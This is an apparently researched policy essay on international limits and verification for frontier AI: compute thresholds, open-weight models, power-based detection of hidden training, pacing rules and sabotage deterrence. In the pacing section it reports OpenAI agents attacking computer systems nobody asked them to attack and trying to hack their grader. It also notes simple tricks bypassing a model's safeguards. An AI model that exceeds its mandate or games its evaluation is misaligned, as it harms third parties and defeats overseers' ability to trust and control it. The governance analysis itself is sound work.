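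Clusters eventually undermined the whole approach, because the limits applied to the speed of a single machine and a buyer could legally import many slower ones and connect them. In 2000 the auditors described the system as "ineffective" in the title of a report. Fast computers still had important military uses, but American officials could no longer deny other countries the necessary speed by licensing individual machines.

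### Applying the test to frontier AI

The strongest AI model that anyone can download is the best available measure of which capabilities are already beyond control. In December 2026 that was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on the index Raschka used, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A government can't recall copies of Kimi from private computers, so a limit can only protect against dangers that begin above Kimi's level or that require something more than the model.

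A limit on the ability to find software flaws and build attacks on them already fails the test if it is set at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to trusted defenders in April 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks without human help, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models. A limit set at OpenAI's Critical level of cyber ability might still pass if no downloadable model has reached that level.

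If an open-weight model can help with known biological weapons, a rule that requires filters on all later models protects much less than before, because users can download that model and remove its safeguards.

Automated AI research passes the test more easily. A laboratory that wants AI to do most of its research needs enough computing power to run many copies of a model and test their ideas, and downloading a model doesn't provide that. This part of the danger is still concentrated in large data centres, mostly in the United States. The result is similar for loss of control if the danger comes mainly from systems stronger than today's open models. But if open models keep catching up at the measured rates, they will match today's best closed models in a few months, so a limit set just above what open models can do now would soon fail.

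The comparison with supercomputers is too pessimistic in one respect. The American government couldn't stop computers from getting faster, and foreign manufacturers would have sold the faster machines if American ones hadn't. But a model becomes uncontrollable when somebody decides to publish its parameters or fails to protect them. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks to test the model's safety and gave selected security partners access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If a company can wait two weeks, two governments can agree on a longer wait for models above a certain level.

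China would give up more than the United States under a ban on publishing model weights, because more of its leading models are open-weight. The ban would also deprive everyone of the benefits of open release, including private use and independent safety research. It could slow the spread of abilities from the leading developers, but falling costs would still let new developers train similar models themselves.

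### What a delay is worth

A commentary in Lawfare concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk, and focus on stronger computer security instead of export bans and strict guardrails. That follows if limits are only meant to stop the spread permanently, but a temporary limit can still be useful if people make use of the delay.

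Pilz and colleagues argue that society's ability to prepare for a dangerous AI capability depends on how much time passes between a leading developer discovering it and malicious or careless people getting it. Mythos Preview is a test case. Anthropic restricted access to the model, and trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 offered a comparable capability about five months later. Without that delay, attackers could have started looking for flaws at the same time as defenders.

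The defenders then had to repair the flaws they had found. In the review of Anthropic's public ledger described earlier, only about 4% of the listed flaws were marked as fixed. A repair can also help attackers for a while, because it shows them where the flaw was. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox repairs into working attacks before users had received the update. It did so for six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each, as Bogaart and colleagues report. Defenders found many flaws in five months, but that was apparently too little time to protect most of the software's users.

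The delay is still useful, but the time could be used better. In late October, after a burst of critical flaws known as "Black October", Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the people who respond to attacks were under strain, but took this as a sign that the system was working. More repair staff and faster updates would have made each month of delay more useful.

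Biology is less favourable because a better model may not be able to cure a disease that a weaker one helped to design. Governments could still use a delay to restrict certain laboratory equipment or to require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. Those measures would keep working after the model had spread.

For loss of control, delay helps only if researchers learn how to monitor and correct stronger systems before someone builds them. Pilz and colleagues add that a leader can't safely use its best model for defence if it can't control that model. The argument for delay is still strongest here, because a serious accident would be impossible to repair. With a year's delay, each state would also lose a year of the benefits, and each government would have to be fairly sure that the other was waiting too.

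Nobody measured how far the supercomputer limits held back foreign weapons programmes, so their history doesn't settle how much delay helps. It does suggest that officials should decide in advance what they want to use the extra time for. A few months would be too short for one preparation that Ansari describes, which is to build chips that count their own operations in a way their owners can't alter. These would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years before enough were in use. With g = 3, an ability that takes 10^27 operations today would take about 2.4 × 10^24 after five and a half years, the shortest of those schedules. The chips would then have to detect training runs smaller than the one that produced DeepSeek's V3.

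## Telling a restricted training run from permitted work

A government that agrees to limit AI training needs to know whether its rival is keeping to the limit. Large data centres are easy to find, and their electricity use can show fairly reliably whether they are training a model. But once a treaty allows some training at a site, inspectors cannot tell from outside whether a particular run is permitted. They need the operator's records, which contain some of the secrets a state most wants to protect.

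### Finding the buildings

A data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and must shed the same amount of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU* that the cooling equipment makes such a site recognisable, because other buildings of that size rarely need rows of cooling towers. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

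Whether this is good enough depends on the limit. If each H100 averages 40% of a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, 10,000 of them take nearly ten months to reach the Californian threshold of 10^26 operations and about a month to reach the European threshold of 10^25. They reach MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 in three days, and even the container with 100 chips reaches it in ten months. A low cap stays useful for longer as training methods improve, but it requires inspectors to find much smaller sites. MIRI's draft treaty would start monitoring at 16 H100s, which would need about five years to reach the cap.

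Satellite images also show little of what a data centre does. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider them unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Electricity records are similarly ambiguous because smelters and paper mills also draw a steady load. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some using as much as 500 megawatts.

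### Counting and connecting the chips

Governments can look for the chips instead of the buildings. Epoch AI could place only about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips in particular data centres, but it traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A state that had secretly gathered a tenth of those could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of that size would be difficult to hide, but they can't rule out a hidden one.

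New chips are easier to track than chips a state already owned when it signed the agreement. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and track it to an approved data centre.

Inspectors who can enter a data centre can check how its chips are connected. In ordinary training, the chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of corrections is 200 gigabytes, while a thousand-word answer to a customer is about 6 kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing the chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. The groups could answer written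 questions but would struggle to train a large model together. Inspectors could enforce this with cameras and visits, without seeing any code.

The slow connections would also hinder permitted services that handle images or video. Developers are learning to train models with less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier, but as they improve, limiting connections will become less effective.

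### Training or inference

Suppose a treaty allows a data centre to run models but not to train them. Training draws power in a different pattern from running a model, because the chips also update the model's parameters.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software used these to tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, including for models that weren't in its training data. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. After they trained the software on other disguises, it caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. An extra rule designed for that disguise raised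 this to at least 98%. But a cheating government wouldn't show inspectors its disguise to help them design such a rule.

Chips also have power and temperature sensors. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used these to detect hidden training and averaged 98.2% accuracy against twenty kinds of disguise, but only about 43% against the hardest. The greater weakness is that the operator controls the software that reports the readings and could replay old ones.

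Fitting an outside probe to each of 100,000 chips would be a large job. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied what a single meter on the facility's power supply could detect. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls with them. In simulations, two readings a second were enough to detect nearly all undisguised runs within five minutes.

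The method gave a false alarm in 1% of five-minute recordings, or about three a day at a facility doing only permitted work. By combining the recordings, Kimpson and colleagues reduced the false alarm rate to about one facility in a thousand. They also tested eight disguises. Only one regularly defeated the detector, and even its strongest form left 87% of runs detectable within a day. That disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to train a small test model. At 2024 prices, it would raise the cost of a $70 million run to about $135 million, which would probably deter a company more than a government seeking a secret lead.

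These results still need testing at a real facility. The meter also detects only a rhythm, and some permitted work, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, has a similar one. Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to tell from permitted work, because a model being trained this way spends much of its time producing answers.

### The size of a run

Once a treaty allows a data centre to do some training, telling training from inference no longer shows whether the centre is complying. Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations per run and a cluster performs 10^24 a day. A permitted run of 9 × 10^25 operations takes 90 days, and a forbidden run of 1.1 × 10^26 takes 110. For the first 90 days the two can look the same from outside, whether the work is commercial or military. If the cluster starts training again on day 91, a meter can't show whether it is working on a new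 model or continuing with the old one. Telling permitted work from restricted work then requires the operator to open its records.

An inspector could compare the electricity a facility used with the work it declared. The difficulty is that the energy needed for an operation varies with the numbers involved, their precision and the chip's settings. If we leave out cooling and other overheads, the most work an operator could hide is:

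hidden operations = declared operations × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Suppose an operator declares 10^25 operations. Each could plausibly take between 1 and 1.4 units of energy, while a hidden operation could take as little as 0.8. The operator could use 1 unit per declared operation, report 1.4, and use the difference for up to 5 × 10^24 hidden operations, provided the chips had time for them.

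Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips and found that an operator could hide work equal to at least 41% of a machine's capacity. The maximum fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions they considered, which included letting the inspector re-run the declared work. For a facility that can perform 10^26 operations in a given period, 41% is four times the European threshold, while 5.9% is below that threshold but almost six times MIRI's cap.

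An inspector could check whether the operator's records were true by re-running the work, but would need the operator's code and data. Scher and Thiergart compare the sensitivity of this material to that of nuclear weapons' locations. They suggest doing the checks in a data centre that both governments trust and releasing only whether the records matched, but no such data centre exists yet.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to stop an operator from rewriting its records. Devices on every cable into and out of a data centre would compute a hash of the traffic, a short string that identifies data without revealing it. The inspector would receive only the hashes, but could later pick some at random and ask the operator to send the original data to the trusted facility, where any alteration would show.

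The inspector would need relatively few of these checks. If an operator has falsified a share *f* of its records, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. With one record in a thousand falsified, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

The hashing devices would make it hard to take the results of secret work out of the data centre, but they wouldn't directly prevent the work. They would therefore help more against a state that wanted to use a forbidden model elsewhere than against loss of control, which could begin while the model was still inside.

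### The purpose of the model

Even complete and truthful records may not show what a model is for. They could show how many operations a training run used and which data the developer used. But a company and an intelligence agency may train a model in the same way, and either could use the result.

A rule that applies to all training above a certain size avoids the question of what a training run is for, but it might be the wrong rule. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, point out that proving a model stayed below a limit doesn't prove that the limit prevents the danger. They also recommend protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff, neither of which needs new technology. An engineer may know why a laboratory trained a model, which can't be learned by measuring computer use, but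 inspectors would have to trust that the engineer was free to speak.

### What the hardware can do now and later

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 ways of using hardware to monitor AI, check what its owners declare, or enforce limits. Some fall into more than one group because an early version is much easier to build than a secure one.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, rough power monitoring, visits by inspectors, export controls |
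| Near term, with engineering but no basic research | A registry of chips, software that estimates a chip's location, limits on connections between groups of chips |
| Needs research | Chips that count their own operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Training that can start only after several governments approve it cryptographically, connection limits built into chips |

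The tools that are ready mostly suit a government regulating its own companies. Cloud billing records, for example, don't cover a state's own data centres. A treaty between rivals would rely more on tools that still need research, although visits by inspectors are an important exception. Ansari doesn't rate any of the 20 tools as impossible, but thinks some may arrive too late. Governments can require new features in chips while a few companies make nearly all the chips, but that concentration could weaken by about 2032 on a pessimistic estimate or 2036 on an optimistic one. Designing secure counters and getting enough into use would take most of that time.

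Ansari also judged that software for recognising training could be used now if the operator cooperates, but noted that nobody had systematically tested it against deliberate disguise. Studies by Rahman and Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp, and Kimpson and colleagues have since begun that testing. Their results make a ban on all training at a site look easier to check, but they don't help much with checking a limit on the size of a run.

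Ansari argues that governments don't need tamper-proof chips. A state with a good laboratory could probably alter a few chips, but altering thousands one by one would be impractical, so inspectors could rely on chips that would reveal tampering and examine a sample. A secret change during design or manufacturing would be more serious because it could affect every chip of that type.

### Two missiles that looked alike

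Arms inspectors have solved a similar problem. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the longer-range SS-25. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes their first stages as identical. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, calls them only "physically similar". Both missiles left the factory at Votkinsk in similar canisters on similar railway cars, so the Americans worried that an SS-25 canister might contain an SS-20.

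The missiles differed above the first stage. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long while the SS-25's was 3.07. At the factory gate, American inspectors could weigh and measure the railway cars and scan the missile inside its canister. They could also have a canister opened eight times a year.

Inspectors at missile bases could tell SS-20s from SS-25s by their neutron patterns, which differed because an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one. FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains that in 1989 the Americans measured known examples of both missiles, and Soviet escorts confirmed the results. On later visits, inspectors compared the reading from each canister with these measurements. If the reading differed by more than 50%, the Soviets had to open the canister. Inspectors could also choose a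 canister at random to be opened, regardless of the readings.

This worked because each missile had fixed physical properties that both governments agreed identified it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no equivalent measurement that could reveal harmful behaviour in advance. An inspector with full access could read every parameter in a model exactly, but nobody can reliably predict from them what the model will do in a new situation. Researchers are studying how models work internally, but their methods don't yet give answers that experts would generally accept.

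A model's behaviour changes with its user's instructions and the tools connected to it, whereas a change of commander couldn't turn an SS-25 missile into an SS-20.

Inspectors could still use reference measurements for a narrower purpose. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting an inspector read the code once to confirm that a group of chips is running only an approved model, and record the chips' power use at the same time. Later, the inspector would check only whether power use still matched that record. However, each new model would need a new reference measurement, and a match would show only what kind of work the chips were doing.

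### Fear of spying, limited access and doubt

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and every inspection was also a chance to spy. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Daley used this example in August 2026 to argue that the difficulties of verifying an AI agreement would make one another worse.

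A state that fears spying will limit what inspectors can see. That leaves doubt about whether it is complying, and opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the fear of spying.

As AI improves, it can find more violations in the same monitoring data, but it can also find more secrets, so a government has to consider what a rival's future systems might discover in old records. For example, a power meter that detects forbidden training might also help a rival learn how to train better models. A training run's power use follows a rhythm that depends partly on the size of the model and the arrangement of the chips, and Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have already used physical signals of this kind to reconstruct the designs of neural networks.

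This is why Daley wants evidence of compliance kept separate from secrets, a property called "filterability". The inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on their promise to ignore what they shouldn't have seen. Before governments adopt a system, experts should test how much it reveals when inspectors ask many questions and combine the answers with other information.

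The hashing devices would meet part of this requirement, because the operator could watch every hash that left the building, but the number of hashes might still show how busy the data centre was. Rules for inspectors also cannot limit what a government learns from its own satellites and spies, so Daley expects filterability to slow the cycle but not end it.

The missile inspectors faced a version of this problem and resolved it. In March 1990, Soviet officials let missiles leave Votkinsk without passing through the American scanner. According to FAS, their concerns included how the Americans stored the tapes of the scans. The US secretary of state protested, experts from both countries spent five days at the factory, and by the end of the month the scanner was working under new procedures. It helped that the treaty already gave the Americans a right to scan and that the scanner served one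 narrow purpose. An inspector who had to establish the size of a training run would need to ask for much more.

Daley considers a modest scheme in which each side declares its large training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them. This would give warning of a powerful new model, but it wouldn't control what models can do, because developers can reach the same ability without a run that large.

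The warning is more useful the earlier it comes. A cluster that performs 10^24 operations a day takes 100 days to reach 10^26. A government that learned of an undeclared run in the first week would have about three months to demand an explanation or prepare a response.

Daley wants scientists, companies and chipmakers to test monitoring methods together before governments commit to negotiating positions. An international group of scientists spent two decades doing this for the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty. For AI, Daley proposes much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially or separately in each country.

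## Combined, process-based and revisable limits

A limit can rest on more than one measurement. Governments could use training compute to decide which models to test, then use the test results to decide what the developer must do. They could also slow down one risky step, such as using a new model to build the next one, or restrict only systems that combine several risky properties. Some strategists would skip an agreed limit and have states threaten to sabotage any rival project that goes too far.

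### Compute first, then a test

In June 2026 Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests of four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go this far. *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026) reports that the tests would apply only above a compute threshold and that the government could block an unsafe release. It compares the scheme to American aviation regulation.

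*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes the steps in more detail. A company tells its government about a planned run above 10^26 FLOP and submits a written case that the run will be acceptably safe, as nuclear power station operators do. Independent evaluators later test the model. If the results are poor, the regulator can demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before release. Eventually, companies might need approval before starting such a run.

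In a made-up example, developers train 200 models in a year, and 10 of them are dangerous. A compute threshold flags 48 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones. Tests, the second step, correctly identify 7 of those 8 but misclassify 2 of the 40 harmless models as dangerous, so regulators restrict 9 models. A ban based on compute alone would have stopped all 48. Adding tests therefore spares 38 harmless models, but it also lets through one dangerous model that the ban would have stopped, because regulators restrict a model only if it both exceeds the threshold and fails the tests.

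Adding checks in sequence can only make a rule more lenient, so regulators need another way to catch dangerous models below the threshold. Regardless of training compute, they could require a test of any model trained on the outputs of a tested one, or of any system that does AI research inside a laboratory. The European Commission's power to designate smaller models is a similar exception.

States could accept a layered rule more easily than a compute ban, but the difficult decision would then depend on the test, which a state could run carelessly.

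### Who moves the limits

Negotiators would have to revise the numbers quickly. In the earlier example, a fixed limit of 10^26 FLOP lasted about 25 months before developers could build the dangerous model legally. If a revision takes 18 months to negotiate, the talks have to start within seven months of signing.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, to develop common standards and check that national regulators apply them. States that failed to meet the standards couldn't import the most advanced chips. Many steps in the production of AI chips have only one to three suppliers, while each dual-use item on the international nuclear export list has between 6 and 59. This concentration would give the agency power over most countries, but much less over the United States, whose companies design the leading chips. China might value access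 to the chips highly as a reward, but the United States would first have to relax its export controls.

An agency's advice is of little use if a member can block it. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, no single member can block tighter limits on a chemical the treaty already covers. Members can tighten those limits by a two-thirds vote, provided that majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries agree, and the change then binds the members that voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

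Two states can't outvote each other, so the outcome of a disagreement depends on the treaty's default. If the default is to keep the old limit, a state that benefits from a weak limit can keep it weak by refusing every change. The treaty could instead divide the compute limit by three each year unless both governments agree to leave it unchanged. That would roughly match the rate at which training became more efficient in the example, and a state that wanted a higher limit would have to offer something in return. The schedule could turn out too strict and forbid harmless models, so a technical body should be able to recommend a delay.

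No voting rule or schedule can keep a state in the treaty if it would rather leave than comply, but a long notice period for withdrawal would at least give its rival time to respond.

### A waiting period between models

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and in the incident involving Hugging Face, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents had also tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

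The second essay, in November, proposed a limit on automated AI research, which Amodei calls recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Amodei uses it for a range of work. At one end, companies have for years had models write code that filters training data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without any human intervention or understanding.

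Amodei proposes a limit between these extremes: a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own experimental wait is only 14 days. The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that it was moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work.

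A wait is attractive because it restricts so little. A company could still sell the new model to hospitals, and an army could still use it to plan supplies. Only the step that might lead to runaway acceleration would be delayed. A state that secretly broke the rule would gain only some weeks or months of faster research, so it would have less reason to cheat than under a permanent ban.

The wait may also achieve little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models separate us from a system Anthropic can't stop. Six waits of 14 days would delay that system by at most 84 days, since researchers would carry on with the previous model during each wait. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop altogether instead.

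In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate the delay. The first column below shows the arrival of AI that fully automates AI research, and the second shows the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The figures are medians, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain.

| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
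|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

By the same method, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues.

These delays are short enough for the United States to impose alone. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports Amodei's view that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A delay of two to five months would use up a good part of that lead, perhaps most of it, but not all. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. No American lead would last that long, so China would have to slow down too.

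The wording would also need work, because if the wait applies only to a "significantly" better model, a company can improve its model in small steps and start using each version immediately. Suppose a wait begins when a model scores 10 points above its predecessor, and the company introduces a new version every 4 points. No version triggers the wait, although the fifth new version scores 20 points above the original model. The rule should therefore compare each version with the last model that went through a wait. Lifland's estimates assume that even small improvements have to wait, an assumption Lifland calls generous.

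It is harder to decide which research counts. The 14-day wait covers work aimed at improving capabilities, so staff can still use the new model for safety work. But if the model finds an error in the training software while looking for security flaws, fixing it will probably improve the next model too. An evaluator would have to judge a task's purpose from the task itself, which is as hard here as it was when telling military and civilian work apart.

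### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Someone with access to a company's logs might notice that an engineer gave a new model a forbidden research task on the third day of a waiting period, which a power meter can't detect. Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that they can check whether the company keeps its promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

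Anthropic made this commitment by itself in September. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervision works only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of the money will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and until then has a reason not to offend the company. Karpf compared the arrangement to the one between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop the energy company's fraud.

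*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the November essay, answers the first half of this objection by calling for legislation that would require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, outside tests, the waiting period and a rule for pacing capabilities. In passages that Lifland quotes, Amodei adds that the government should be able to block internal training as well as public releases. The problem of pay remains. It helps that METR took no money from Anthropic for its October assessment, but Anthropic still decided what METR could publish.

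Between rival states, the main difficulty is the evaluator's nationality. A Chinese evaluator with an employee's access to Anthropic would learn how the company builds its models, and the US government would never agree to that. Each country could instead use its own evaluators and tell the other only whether its companies had complied. Each government would then have to trust that the other's evaluators were free to report a breach by their own country.

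### Pacing and export controls

Amodei rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls in place. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei used his September essay to ask Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. In November he also endorsed three American bills, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, identifies as the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security proposals.

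China's commerce ministry called the September essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei's hope that the restrictions would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the state-run newspaper that it was contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold the country back.

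The two aims fit together from an American point of view, because a country with a longer lead can slow down for longer before its rival catches up. To Beijing, the same plan looks like an offer to stop the race once China has fallen further behind. The plan also gives up a bargaining tool. Belfield would let states buy advanced chips if they accept inspections, but the United States can't use chips to reward compliance if it withholds them whatever China does.

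Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it was serious, and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. It would resume only if those talks failed, and then as slowly as it could without losing to China. This might persuade China that the United States wasn't just protecting its lead, but the United States would give up part of that lead before China had promised anything.

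In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what Amodei means by a lead, including which capabilities it covers, how large it is and how long it lasts. Bauschard also asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. Other authors argue that China would attack the project before it succeeded.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed another kind of line in the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre argues that the danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent at once. A program that predicts protein shapes is very capable but only at one task, and a self-driving car acts by itself but only drives. Aguirre would let companies develop tools with one or two of these properties, but not systems that match or exceed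 human ability in all three.

To enforce this, Aguirre would cap training at 10^27 FLOP and inference at 10^20 operations a second, and would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine the three properties. The second cap is about what 100,000 H100 chips can do at full speed. Unlike the laws described earlier, it would restrict inference directly, so a developer couldn't avoid the rule by letting a smaller model compute for longer.

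A combination of properties such as autonomy and generality describes what might escape human control better than any single number does. A model that can't pursue a plan by itself is unlikely to evade its developers, and so is one that can only fold proteins.

Firms and armed forces both want the combination of abilities that Aguirre's rule would limit. A company saves most when a system can take over a whole job, which requires it to handle varied tasks without constant instructions. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts were for much the same kind of system. Anthropic already has agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Many weapons, however, need only part of this combination. A drone that has lost its radio link needs autonomy, but it doesn't need to write legal contracts. Aguirre's rule would therefore let an army keep most of its autonomous weapons, but the army would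 have to limit the general-purpose agents it wants for planning and cyber operations.

In the earlier example, A = 10 and D = 4. Suppose the rule covers 80% of the danger and 60% of the advantage. A state that broke it alone would gain 6 and lose 3.2, so states would still be tempted to cheat even though the rule targets the danger well.

Autonomy is also easy to add. A chatbot that waits for a question after every answer has little of it, but a programmer can write software that feeds each answer back as the next instruction and connects the model to a browser and a command line. This turns the permitted tool into something close to the forbidden agent without changing the model's parameters. Inspectors could classify a model as autonomous if it would take only a few days' work to make it so, but the rule would then cover most leading commercial models. They would also need to decide how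 much of each property counts as "high", which means negotiating three thresholds instead of one.

### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that states may restrain each other without a treaty. They say no major power would let a rival build an AI system that could dominate it. It would spy on the project, corrupt its training runs, attack its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If every state expects this response, they argue, none will try for dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

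In the earlier example, a state that built alone gained 6. Now suppose its rival wrecks the project with probability *s*, in which case the builder loses 3. Building alone is then worth 6(1 − *s*) − 3*s*, which falls below zero once *s* passes two-thirds. A credible threat of sabotage can therefore substitute for an agreement. Its great advantage when two governments don't trust each other is that it needs no inspectors or signatures.

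Critics object that nobody knows which projects would justify an attack. A nuclear missile launch is unmistakable, but a very large training run could be ordinary commercial work. Suppose 1 of 20 large projects is dangerous, and a state's spies recognise it 90% of the time but wrongly raise the alarm over 10% of the others. On average, they would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones. If the state attacked after every alarm, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit ordinary work, and the victims would probably retaliate.

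Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that the project to watch for is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves at great speed. They also want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, and to let AI-assisted inspectors confirm that a project stays within declared limits. Governments could then leave alone the data centres that serve ordinary customers.

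This narrows the trigger but doesn't make it clear. Even with Anthropic's help, METR couldn't say for certain whether the company's progress had doubled. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a similar judgment from fragments of stolen information, before the project gave its owner the means to defend itself. If the trigger is unclear, a cautious government might stay well away from it, while a confident government might assume it was still some distance from reaching it. The reply also brings back much of what the threat was supposed to avoid, because declared limits and inspections make up most of a treaty.

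### Limits that both sides can recognise

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) why some limits hold even between enemies who can't negotiate. The armies of the Second World War largely refrained from using poison gas against each other on the battlefield. Each side could think of the limit "no gas" on its own and expect the other to think of it too. If the limit had been "some gas", they would have had to decide how much, where and against whom, with no reason to arrive at the same answers.

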